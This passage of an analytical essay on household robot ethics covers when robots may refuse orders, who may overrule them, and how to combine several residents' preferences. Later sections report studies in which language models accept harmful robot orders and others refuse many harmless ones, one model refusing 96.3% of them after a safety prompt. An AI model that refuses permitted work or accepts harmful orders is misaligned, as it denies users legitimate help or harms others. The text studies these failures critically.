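obl(*X*) ∧ ¬per(¬*X*) ⇒ goal(*X*)

In words, the robot adopts *X* as a goal if its role obliges it to do *X* and no principle permits it to leave *X* undone. A supervisor can oblige it to do ordinary tasks, but only an administrator can oblige it to do certain others. The only principle in their example permits the robot to leave *X* undone if *X* could possibly harm anyone, including the robot. Taken literally, this would excuse it from nearly all housework, since a dropped plate could cut someone. The program avoids this because the researchers specify by hand which situations count as harmful.

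In their demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. It refuses because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot answers that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and it walks. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that the refusal swaps Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot puts its own safety before an order.

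The demonstration shows only that the mechanism can work. The robot had no way to check the promise, which matters little when the robot is the one that would fall. But if the mother promises that the teenager will move out of the way of the armchair, she is vouching for someone else's safety, and it is less clear that her word should be enough.

### Reasons for refusing and the power to overrule them

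*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on autonomous agents, argues that a robot must give reasons for refusing an order. It also argues that, in at least some cases, people must have an *override*, the power to make the robot carry out an order it has refused.

In their scheme, the robot checks whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it violates a norm, and finally whether it would be inefficient. Checking every order would waste time, so the robot might do this only when prompted, for example by an order that interrupts another task. The table shows who makes the final decision for each kind of refusal. Most of the household examples are invented.

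| Reason for refusing | Household example | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | Make a sandwich when there is no food | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Bring the mother a stool to stand on | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | Carry an armchair above the teenager's head | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Fetch a ball from the pond | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Read out the guest's diary | Yes |
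| Antisocial | Play loud music at three in the morning | Yes |
| Illegal | Water the garden during a hosepipe ban | Yes |
| Inefficient | Mop a spill that another robot is due to clean | In an emergency |

If the robot refuses an order on safety grounds, it has to give an analysis of the danger. If it could not do the task, it has to report what it tried. To overrule the robot, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability for the consequences. When the robot objects that an order violates a norm, Slavkovik and colleagues also want the user and robot to exchange arguments.

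They contradict themselves about whether users may overrule a refusal that protects them. In one example, a robot guide dog refuses to cross the road because a driver is running a red light, and they write that its blind owner should not be able to force it. Yet in their table, users may overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to assume that the table applies to users who know about the danger. The blind owner ordered the robot to go because she did not know about the car.

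### Accepting a risk for oneself and for others

The most important line in the table separates danger to the user from danger to other people. Slavkovik and colleagues defend it briefly, with the example of an industrial robot. An operator can accept a risk to himself, but the workers nearby have had no chance to accept or reject it. Their argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. When a robot refuses an order to protect someone, the risk to that person is what justifies the refusal.
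2. An adult who understands a risk to herself may accept it.
3. Once she has accepted the risk, it no longer justifies refusing her order.
4. Nobody can accept a risk on someone else's behalf.
5. The speaker can therefore overrule a refusal that protects only her, but not one that protects somebody else.

A defender of *paternalism*, which means overruling a person's choice for her own good, would reject the third step. He would say that some risks are so foolish that a robot should not help a person take them, even if she understands them. But the argument already lets a robot protect people from risks they don't know about. A woman who does not know that the stool has a cracked leg has not accepted the risk of standing on it, so the robot may hold on to the stool until it has told her. Paternalism goes further only by letting the robot keep refusing after she understands the risk and insists.

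The claim that nobody can accept a risk for someone else is too strong. Parents consent to operations on their children. People also expose one another to small risks without asking, as the mother does when she has hot soup carried past the guest. The claim is more plausible if limited to risks well beyond those of ordinary life, with an exception for parents acting for their child's benefit. Engineers would then have to decide which risks count as ordinary.

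The argument supports giving the power to overrule a refusal to whoever bears the risk, so it also does not quite support the published table, which gives that power to "the user". If the robot refuses to bring the mother a stool because she might fall, she can overrule it, but her daughter cannot do so for her. If it refuses an order because carrying it out could harm the guest, the guest can tell it to go ahead.

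### The beer and the bag

Slavkovik and colleagues borrow the case of a robot that refuses its owner's request for a beer because he is an alcoholic. They list this among the refusals that a person could most acceptably dispute. By the argument above, the owner can overrule the robot because he would suffer most from the drink.

Addiction affects his judgement, so the order he gives at eight in the evening may not reflect what he wants on the whole. The best evidence of that would come from him. If he told the robot on Sunday morning to refuse him beer, his two orders conflict, and the robot can follow the one he gave when sober without imposing anybody else's view of his good. He should still be able to withdraw that instruction, perhaps after a day's delay. If he never gave one, the only grounds for refusing are a general belief that alcoholics should not drink or a relative's opinion that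 he should not. The robot can remind him of that once and then bring the beer.

A refusal would also affect some people much more than others. A man who can walk will go to the fridge himself, so the refusal delays him by half a minute. If he cannot walk, the robot decides whether he drinks at all. But if he becomes violent towards his wife when drunk, a refusal protects her, and he cannot overrule it on her behalf. If he is planning to drive, the robot should decline to fetch the car keys, whether or not it brings him the beer.

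Paster and colleagues take a more protective approach in their entry for a 2023 robot ethics competition. They borrow the idea of *intelligent disobedience* from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey commands that would endanger their handlers. In their example, Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression, misses smoking, which his care home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes.

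The robot goes through five steps. It starts from a permanent goal, Mohammed's health, and identifies his immediate goal, which is to relax. To work out how he plans to relax, it offers him chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke. It then checks his plan against the permanent goal and finds a conflict. Finally, it tries to resolve the conflict by declining to fetch the bag and suggesting gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. The proposal reports no test results.

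His insistence is weaker evidence that he wants cigarettes than the robot assumes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot initially gives a 40% chance that he wants cigarettes, a 20% chance that he wants a phone from the bag, and a 40% chance that anything relaxing will do. Someone who wants cigarettes or a phone will insist on the bag 90% of the time, and someone who would be happy with gum only 10% of the time. After he insists, the chance that he wants cigarettes is 62% and the chance that he wants his phone is 31%. His insistence makes it unlikely that gum would do, but it doesn't help the robot tell whether he wants the cigarettes or the phone. If the robot withholds the bag, it will keep a depressed man from his phone in almost a third of such cases.

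Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone, and that they assume Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were entirely his. A care home can ban smoking because smoke and fire affect other residents, but bringing Mohammed his own bag does not expose anyone to smoke. The robot could bring it and remind him of the rule. In his own home, with nobody else there, even that reminder would need to be brief.

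### The locked bedroom

Suppose a father orders the robot to lock his eight-year-old daughter in her bedroom for the evening because she has been rude. He has the authority to send her to her room, but a locked door could trap her in a fire, and she may be frightened or need the toilet. The risk falls on her, and he is not accepting it for her benefit, as he would be if he consented to an operation she needed. The robot should refuse, even if he insists.

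Under the published table, the father can overrule the robot if it classes the order as "unethical", but not if it classes the locked door as unsafe for the child. He can overrule a robot that considers the fire risk negligible and objects only that locking a child up is cruel. Two robots with the same evidence and equally strong objections could therefore give the child different protection.

A ban on restricting a child's movements would not work either. If a parent drops a glass in the kitchen and orders the robot to hold the door shut for a minute to keep a barefoot toddler out, the robot should obey. Whether it should obey other orders like this depends on how long the child is shut in, whether she can get out in an emergency, and whom the confinement is meant to help. A manufacturer could reduce most of this to a simple rule that the robot may block the way to a danger but never lock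 a person in.

If the robot refused, the girl's father could still lock her in himself. Refusing only withholds the robot's help, which interferes much less than unlocking the door against his wishes or calling somebody. Whether the robot should do either depends on how much danger she is in, as it did in the bathroom door case.

### Searching the guest's bag

An owner who cannot find her ring orders the robot to search a guest's bag while the guest is in the shower. Nobody is in physical danger, so the robot can object only that the search is unethical and perhaps illegal. The published table lets the owner overrule both objections.

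Slavkovik and colleagues argue that even autonomous machines are primarily tools that extend a person's will. A person should therefore be able to make a machine violate a norm, provided she understands that it will do so and accepts liability. In one of their examples, a passenger who needs to get to hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, and forces it to turn when it refuses. This view is appealing because a robot that could never break a rule would be dangerous in an emergency. People may also need to overrule a robot when a law is unjust or the robot has misread it.

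But the owner's liability does not protect the guest. The guest may never find out about the search, and even if she wins damages, the owner will still know what was in the bag. The owner can't waive the guest's privacy or accept a physical risk on the guest's behalf, so the robot's refusal should stand here, as it does when an order endangers someone else.

The same problem affects one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, in which an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. They call this a conscientious objection, which the user can overrule according to their table. The people who would lose their savings to the phishing are in the same position as the workers near the industrial robot. The table below compares the published rule with one that lets only the person harmed overrule the robot.

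| Refused order | Who would bear the harm | Who may overrule under the published table | Who may overrule if only the person harmed can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a beer to the owner, who is an alcoholic | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Lock the daughter in her room | The daughter | The father, but only if the robot calls it unethical rather than unsafe | Nobody, since she is a child |
| Search the guest's bag | The guest | The owner | The guest |
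| Send phishing emails | The recipients | The user | Nobody in the house |
| Water the garden during a hosepipe ban | Everyone, very slightly | The owner | The owner, if trivial harms do not count |

The rule based on who is harmed seems better for the bag and the emails. It also lets the owner water her tomatoes, so the robot doesn't have to enforce every law in her home. The rule is harder to apply to harms spread thinly across many people, such as noise or tax evasion, because nobody in particular can consent to them. Liability may be an adequate safeguard against these harms.

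Instead of searching the guest's bag, the robot could suggest asking her to open it. She may be happy to do so, and the ring may be somewhere else, such as behind the sink.

### When the robot is wrong about the danger

Suppose an owner tells her robot to serve a guest walnut cake. The robot refuses because it overheard the guest say on the phone that nuts could kill her. The guest was actually repeating what her son's teacher had said about another child. The owner knows the guest eats nuts, but she cannot overrule the refusal because it is meant to protect the guest.

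If the person at risk can overrule the robot, a guest can quickly resolve a mistaken refusal by saying that she is not allergic. This does not help if that person is a baby, asleep or out of the house. The person giving the order therefore also needs a way to correct the robot's facts, which is different from overruling it. An owner who says that a bottle marked "bleach" contains water is not asking the robot to accept a danger. The robot can check some corrections by looking or by asking somebody else. It should require better evidence when a mistake could kill, since someone with bad intentions could also say that the bottle contains water.

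If dangerous orders are rare, mistaken refusals may be as common as false fall alarms. A mistaken refusal to serve cake does little harm, because the owner can cut a slice herself, but a robot that mistakes a firefighter for a burglar and refuses to unlock the front door could cause a death. So when nobody can overrule a refusal, people should still be able to do the task by hand.

### How people respond to a refusal

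There is some evidence that people trust robots that refuse dangerous orders. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 54 people read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to lift a crate heavier than its limit. The robot either obeyed, refused and expressed concern about the harm it might do, or refused and suggested a safer alternative, such as fetching a trolley. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

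| Response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 2.84 |
| Refuses with empathy | 6.11 |
| Refuses and suggests an alternative | 6.20 |

The gap between obeying and refusing is very large, while the two styles of refusal hardly differ. Participants thought the robot that suggested an alternative was the safest and the empathic one was the most empathetic. But every order was clearly dangerous, and no robot refused by mistake or without explanation, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react if a robot wrongly kept a cake from a guest. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine, and none of them saw a robot.

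Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to help build a simulation, Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, in which a robot can obey, refuse in four different ways, ask for clarification or propose something else. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2% of risky orders. Four trained versions caused harm on 1.3% to 1.9% of risky orders from the kinds of simulated people they had trained with, and on 8.3% to 11.4% when the people were unfamiliar and disturbances were added. According to the paper's abstract, one method, which blocks unsafe actions outright, eliminates unsafe obedience, but the paper's figures for this method are 1.3% and 8.3%.

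The simulation is more useful for comparing strategies than for estimating how often a real robot would cause harm. When the researchers removed the options to ask and to propose an alternative, so that the robots could only obey or refuse, the harm rate on familiar people rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. A combined score for refusing the right orders fell from 0.81 to 0.46 (1 is perfect).

Wording also affects how people see a robot, according to an online experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe. In videos, a robot taught two people a board game. When one of them left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot replied with either a mild question, such as whether the person was sure they should be asking, or a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

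The 58 participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and they liked the robot distinctly less after it. The evidence that they found the mild question too soft for the request involving the wallet was weaker, and the question did not clearly make the robot less likeable. Briggs and colleagues conclude that an uncertain robot should choose the gentler wording. The experiment measured likeability and harshness, not trust, so it does not show that people rely more on a robot that refuses tactfully. But it suggests that a robot whose owner wants a guest's bag searched should clearly decline without calling the owner a bad person.

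A robot's protest can also make people give up an order they are entitled to insist on. In experiments by Briggs and Scheutz, people told a robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, including one it had just built. It objected to destroying that tower and eventually showed signs of distress, but would have obeyed after three further requests. Between a third and a half of those who returned to that tower gave up before making all three. Briggs and Scheutz see this as encouraging evidence that robots can steer people away from wrongdoing, but the robot had no good reason to protect the cans. An elderly man might give up on his beer or his bag just as easily, so a right to overrule may not protect people who find it hard to argue.

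### Harmful orders that current models accept

Before anyone can overrule a refusal, the robot has to recognise that it should refuse. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from late 2023 to judge possible tasks for a robot. Each approved at least one seriously harmful task, and all four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a walking frame. The chatbots were better at rejecting an order that named a crime than one that described the same act in neutral words. The researchers ran each test only once, and those chatbots are now old.

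Nakao and Takemoto (2026) provide newer and more extensive evidence in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave 72 language models, released up to April 2026, control of a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful orders, such as one to display a patient's records on the television. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated medical ethics. The average violation rate was 54.4%, with a median of 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

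Newer and larger models tended to do better, so the latest ones may well have improved on these figures. Models were generally better at refusing openly destructive orders, such as ripping out an alarm panel, than plausible ones, such as ignoring the alarm. At home, a dangerous order may also sound reasonable. If the owner's mother calls from the bathroom and the owner says "Leave her, she only wants attention", the robot can't tell from those words that the mother has fallen.

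Nakao and Takemoto also tested harmless versions of the same orders, and the models refused 11.9% of them on average. Some of the safer models refused far more, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46.3%. Across all 72 models, accepting harmful orders was not linked to refusing harmless ones, so a developer can in principle reduce both errors. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that accepted fewer harmful orders refused more harmless ones.

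Telling a model to behave responsibly did not solve the problem. In the 17 models that had violated medical ethics most often, this reminder reduced violations only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7%. A robot maker that adds such an instruction could therefore end up with a robot that is hardly any safer, or one that refuses almost every order.

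### The case for near-total obedience

These errors support the view that a home robot should do nearly everything its owner orders. People can plan around a machine if they know what it will do. A washing machine that sometimes refused to run would be useless, even if its reasons were good. A robot that refuses orders based on its own judgment of a situation will seem erratic to people who judge it differently. They may hide their purposes from it or do the job in a more dangerous way. If the mother learns the robot won't bring the stool, she may climb on the bath instead.

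Obedience also makes it clearer that the owner is to blame when a robot correctly carries out a harmful order. If a robot can refuse and its refusal causes harm, it may be unclear whether the owner, the maker or the software supplier is responsible. Knives and cars also work whatever their owners' purposes, and the law deals with people who misuse them. Slavkovik and colleagues keep responsibility clear by making whoever overrules a refusal liable for that decision.

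If the owner cannot overrule a robot's refusal, the manufacturer is in practice imposing a rule on the household, and an update could apply that rule overnight in every home with that robot. Many people would object to a manufacturer deciding what they may drink, read or say at home, even if they agreed with most of its decisions.

The argument from autonomy is strongest for disabled people. An able-bodied woman can eat too much cake, stay up all night or burn her old letters without asking anybody. A woman who cannot use her arms needs the robot for all of this, so every refusal takes away a freedom other people have. If it refused a third of her harmless orders, as one model did in the hospital test, she might be better off with a less intelligent machine that always obeyed. She would also have to justify her private choices several times a day to a robot she had bought to make her independent.

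For orders that affect only the speaker, I think the case for obeying is stronger than the case for refusing. The robot can warn her about a danger she may have missed, but should then obey. Under the theorems about obedience, a robot has reason to depart from orders only when it understands its owner well, and today's robots do not.

The case for obedience is weaker when orders are aimed at other people. Predictability does not require obedience, since a robot that never locks anyone in is as predictable as one that always does so on command. Unlike a knife, a robot can search a bag while its owner is at work. The owner's autonomy does not benefit a guest, and liability helps her only after the harm. A robot could therefore obey by default but refuse a short, published list of actions unless the person affected consents, such as confining someone, searching their belongings or taking away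 their walking frame. An owner who objects to the list could buy a different robot, but without the list, her mother and the guest would not have that choice.

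## Several people, one robot: whose preferences count

Most household disagreements about a robot concern ordinary matters, such as where it goes at night, and everyone involved may want something reasonable. A short list of forbidden actions settles few of these disagreements. To settle the rest, the robot needs a rule for combining what different people want.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to patrol the house at night with its camera on, looking for burglars and for anyone who has fallen. The patrol has three settings: all rooms, common rooms only, or off. The mother likes that the robot would find her if she fell, and she hardly minds a camera in her bedroom. The teenager does not want a camera in their bedroom while they sleep. Each of them scores the settings from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented).

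| Patrol | Owner | Mother | Teenager | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rooms | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Common rooms only | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

### Four rules for one patrol

If the owner decides, the robot patrols all rooms. It also patrols all rooms if it maximises the sum of the scores, which is 19 for that option and 18 for common rooms. If it maximises the lowest score instead, to protect the worst-off person, it patrols only the common rooms, where no score is below 5.

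The household could also give each person rights that apply regardless of the total scores. If the teenager may bar the camera from their own bedroom, the robot can't patrol all rooms, however much the others would like it to. Patrolling only the common rooms then has the highest total, with 18 against 12 for no patrol.

Every rule has a weakness. The owner's rule would choose all rooms even if the other two people scored that option 0. Under the sum rule, the teenager loses 5 points so that the owner can gain 4 and the mother 2. The worst-off rule can give up large gains for a very small one. It would choose a setting that everyone scores 5 over one that scores 10, 10 and 4.9. Rights only rule options out, so the robot still needs another rule to choose among the rest. Somebody also has to decide how far each right extends. If the teenager could bar the camera from the landing as well, the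 mother might lie there all night after a fall.

The teenager objects to only one room, which suggests a fourth setting: every room except theirs. If the owner and the mother each score it 9 and the teenager scores it 5, its total is 23, higher than any of the original three, and its lowest score is as high as that of common rooms. A robot should therefore check whether it has considered enough settings before it applies any rule.

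### How to win by exaggerating

Suppose the robot has only the original settings and uses the sum. If the teenager reports 10 for common rooms instead of 5, the total for common rooms rises to 23 and exceeds the 19 for all rooms. Any report above 6 would have been enough. By lying, the teenager gets an outcome worth 5 to them instead of 0.

The owner can do the same. If she reports 0 for common rooms instead of 6, the total for that option falls to 17 and the robot patrols all rooms again. After a few rounds of this, everyone may report only zeros and tens, and the robot will no longer be able to infer how much anybody minds.

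The worst-off rule has the same problem. If the owner alone reports 0 for common rooms, the lowest score for every setting is 0. A robot that breaks ties by the sum of the scores will then choose all rooms, as she wanted.

Under the owner's rule, nobody gains by lying, because only one person's answer matters and she does best by telling the truth. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to any rule that turns people's rankings into a single choice without using chance, allows every possible ranking, and can produce at least three outcomes. Under such a rule, either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. A more general theorem by Gibbard extends this to rules that use scores, such as the sum.

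A household can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions, but each option has a drawback. For example, the robot could draw a name every evening and use that person's favourite setting. Nobody would gain by lying, but the robot would patrol all rooms on about two nights in three and none on the others. It would never patrol just the common rooms, the only setting that all three people find tolerable.

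The household could also limit the choice to two settings. The teenager's right to bar the camera does this by ruling out the "all rooms" setting. The three people can then choose between "common rooms" and "no patrol" by majority vote, and none of them has a reason to lie about which they prefer.

Finally, the settings run from least watching to most, and each person's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning their scores fall steadily on either side of their favourite. The robot could pick the middle one of the three favourites, and nobody could move the result closer to their own favourite by lying. Here two people favour all rooms and one favours none, so the middle favourite is all rooms, which doesn't help the teenager. The rule could also fail if the mother preferred both all rooms and no patrol to common rooms only, perhaps because a partial patrol would give her daughter false confidence.

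### Assistance games with several people

In an assistance game with one person, the person has no reason to mislead the robot, because the two share a reward function. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people, each with their own reward function. The robot tries to maximise a combination of these, such as the sum, while each person tries to maximise their own. The robot learns from people's actions, but people can mislead it through their actions just as voters can mislead through their ballots, so Gibbard's result still applies.

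Suppose the robot sets the heating to the average of what people choose when they control it themselves. The owner likes 18 degrees and her mother likes 22, so the robot sets it to 20. If the mother chooses 26 when it is her turn, the average becomes 22, which is what she wants. With two people, the best lie is twice one's own target minus the other person's choice, or 2 × 22 − 18 = 26 in this case. The owner could then bring the average back to 18 by choosing 2 × 18 − 26 = 10 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues derived a general version of this lie for a common kind of inverse reinforcement learning. Their program found the lie very quickly in a small simulated world, so people can't count on manipulation being hard to work out.

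Their remedy is to make people live with their own demonstrations. To get the robot to choose 22 degrees, the mother has to sit through an evening at 26. The person's total reward is then

*c* × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does afterwards),

where *c* measures how much the demonstration itself matters to her. Suppose each degree away from 22 costs her 1 point. If she exaggerates by *x* degrees, she loses *cx* during the demonstration and gains *x*/2 afterwards, so lying pays only if *c* is below one half.

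Fickinger and colleagues call a system *collegial* when people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions. They prove that if people value outcomes in whole numbers up to a maximum *M*, and *c* is greater than *M*, nobody gains by lying under any rule. In the simplest case of a single choice, a person who lies loses at least *c* and can gain at most *M*.

Smaller values of *c* also help. Fickinger and colleagues analysed a vote in which three people choose among three options and a lottery breaks ties. When votes have no consequences of their own, a third of all possible preferences give a person a reason to vote dishonestly in some situation. The share falls to a ninth when a vote's own consequences matter as much as the result.

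For example, suppose a woman values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people have voted for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if she also has to live with the option she votes for, switching loses her 0.1 on that option and gains her only 0.07 from the group's choice, so she votes honestly.

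The remedy suits people who keep doing a job alongside the robot, but most people buy a home robot so that they can stop doing the job. If someone can set the temperature for a winter of a hundred evenings by making the house too hot on one of them, *c* is about 0.01 and that person loses little by exaggerating. In an earlier version of the paper, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), the weight of the demonstrations also falls as the robot acts more often.

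Even honest demonstrations leave out a lot, because they usually show only each person's favorite option. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Patrolling only the common rooms is a compromise of this kind.

To bring out such compromises, Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people take turns choosing what the robot does. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, so each person has a reason to work down their list. The robot then picks an action using these rankings and some randomness. The best possible sum of people's satisfaction can exceed the sum expected from this method by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

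Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found similar limits for systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. With an existing method, one person who lies about their preferences can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But any method that removes all reason to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit for *k* people, which is a third for this family of three.

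One proposal is to estimate how much each person cares about each feature and take the median for that feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. The mother's 26 degrees would have little influence on a median of many people. But the method's guarantees improve as the number of people grows, and a household has only a few. The method also assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently. A patrol that makes the mother safer by filming her bedroom also makes it less private, so the robot can't set safety and privacy separately.

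### Whether one person's ten equals another's

Even if everyone is honest, adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to the owner as it does to the teenager. If each of the teenager's points should instead count *k* times, the totals are 19 for all rooms, 13 + 5*k* for common rooms and 2 + 10*k* for no patrol. The same scores then favour all rooms if *k* is below 1.2, common rooms if it is between 1.2 and 2.2, and no patrol if it is higher.

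The teenager's behaviour can't reveal *k*. Multiplying all their scores by the same number does not change which is highest, so they would make the same choices whether every outcome mattered to them a little or a great deal. Their mistakes don't reveal it either, because in the noisily rational model, a person who cares twice as much and is twice as noisy is just as likely to give each order.

The sum requires the robot to compare gains and losses between people, while the worst-off rule requires it to compare how well off they are. Suppose the teenager is so contented that each setting leaves them 10 points better off than their scores indicate. Adding 10 to all three of the teenager's scores doesn't change which sum is highest, but the lowest score under each setting becomes 9 for all rooms, 6 for common rooms and 0 for no patrol. The worst-off rule now chooses all rooms.

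Such comparisons are an old problem in *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Condorcet and Borda pioneered the field in the 18th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that no method based on rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use more information than rankings, including comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice does not strictly require comparisons of welfare, but defends a broader version of the claim that it does.

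Designers can avoid the question by giving everyone the same total to distribute, as the earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues does. That gives people similar influence, which may be fair, but it does not show that they care equally. A teenager who was once secretly filmed by a stranger may mind the patrol far more than one who just finds it annoying.

A sacrifice is also weak evidence of how one person's preferences compare with another's. If the teenager offers to wash up for a month in return for a camera-free bedroom, the offer shows how much they value privacy relative to their own free time, but not how that wish compares with the owner's fear of burglars. Family members make that comparison by drawing on what they know of one another, and there is little reason to think a robot can do better. A right to bar the camera doesn't require the comparison, which is a practical advantage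 over both the sum and the worst-off rule.

### Weighing people's reasons

A robot could also ask people for their reasons. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, developed for an assistive robot that tests older people for frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the person taking it wants to stop.

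The system represents each reason as an argument with a starting score between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. Arguments can support or attack the two options, and they can support or attack one another. For each argument or option, the system first calculates

*E* = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers.

If *s* is the starting score, the final strength is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) when *E* is positive, and

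*s* − *s* × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) otherwise.

In one example, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The person taking the test is short of time, which counts against repeating it. For repeating, *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat the test.

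Then the person loses their balance. This observation supports the warning about falls, raising the warning's strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The warning attacks repeating, so *E* becomes 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strength of repeating drops to 0.495 and that of not repeating rises to 0.505, so the robot now decides not to repeat. The margin is tiny, but anyone can see which argument changed the decision and dispute it.

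Civit and colleagues also tried every combination of arguments, all with starting scores of 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Arguments included | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | All | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Caregiver | Without the fall warning and its evidence | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |
| Care recipient | All | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Care recipient | Without the fall warning and its evidence | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

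These are shares of possible combinations, 262,144 for the first row and 128 for the third, so they don't measure how often each outcome would occur in a clinic. But the fall warning dominates so strongly that a care recipient who wants another try almost never gets one, although the risk of falling is hers to accept if she understands it.

The system also gives more influence to people who offer more reasons. In the example, the caregiver was ahead at first because two arguments outnumbered one. Someone who split one worry into three would gain influence, much as the teenager did by exaggerating. People choose from a list of arguments that the researchers prepared with staff and care recipients, which limits the problem. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer to detect manipulation. They have so far demonstrated the system only on examples, not in a real setting.

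Reasons are still useful for deciding where the robot patrols, because they show what each person wants to protect. The mother wants the robot to find her if she falls, which doesn't require it to enter the teenager's bedroom. The owner's fear of burglars may not require it either, if that bedroom is on an upper floor with a locked window. Sharing their reasons could therefore lead the family to the fourth setting, which they would not have found from the scores alone.

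### Systems that put one person first

Other systems settle disagreements by deciding in advance whose wishes matter. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a robot whose work is interrupted by other people. In the main example, the user has told the robot to put an apple in the sink, but somebody is washing their hands there. The robot could wait, find another sink, ask the user or tell the person to leave.

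COMMET recognises four kinds of interruption: something is missing, a person is in the way, an object is in the wrong state (such as a closed door), or somebody else speaks to the robot. The user first chooses a response to each of 20 sample cases, five of each kind, and says how urgent each case is. When an interruption occurs, the language model GPT-4o summarises the user's answers to similar cases and picks a response.

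COMMET detects interruptions by comparing the scene with stored examples. If none is close enough, it uses a model that the researchers trained for this purpose. They collected 1,759 samples and tested the system on 224 of them.

| Method | All samples correct | Interruptions correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 50.0% | 5.0 seconds |
| COMMET, larger version | 87.3% | 77.2% | 1.8 seconds |
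| Its trained model alone | 87.3% | 77.2% | 2.0 seconds |

The trained model accounts for all of the accuracy, and the stored examples save only a fifth of a second. COMMET still gets almost a quarter of interruptions wrong. Li, Peng and colleagues also seem to have tuned COMMET's thresholds on the test samples, which would make the results look better than they are. They don't report how accurately it predicts which response the user would prefer, although this is the part that concerns values.

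COMMET learns only the user's wishes. The paper describes other people in the home as possible "disturbances", and says that telling someone at the sink to leave would be best if the user is in a hurry. If that person is the mother, rinsing a cut, her wishes matter only as far as the user has taken them into account.

Systems that recognise several users often rank them. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives each user of a language-model assistant an authority level, weights their preferences by that level, and protects the core goals of the highest-ranked user. It also treats each user's profile as fixed, which may suit an office but does not suit a home where a teenager will soon be an adult.

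Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models follow such a ranking in simulated workplaces. They describe the assistant's task as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of users' preferences, within limits that no weight can override. This method can represent three of the four patrol rules. Putting all the weight on the owner gives the owner's rule, equal weights give the sum, and a limit can protect the teenager's bedroom. The fourth rule, always helping the worst-off person, does not fit because the weights would have to change from one option to another.

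Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible instructions to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. The models also had trouble keeping one user's information from another. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no private information but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it.

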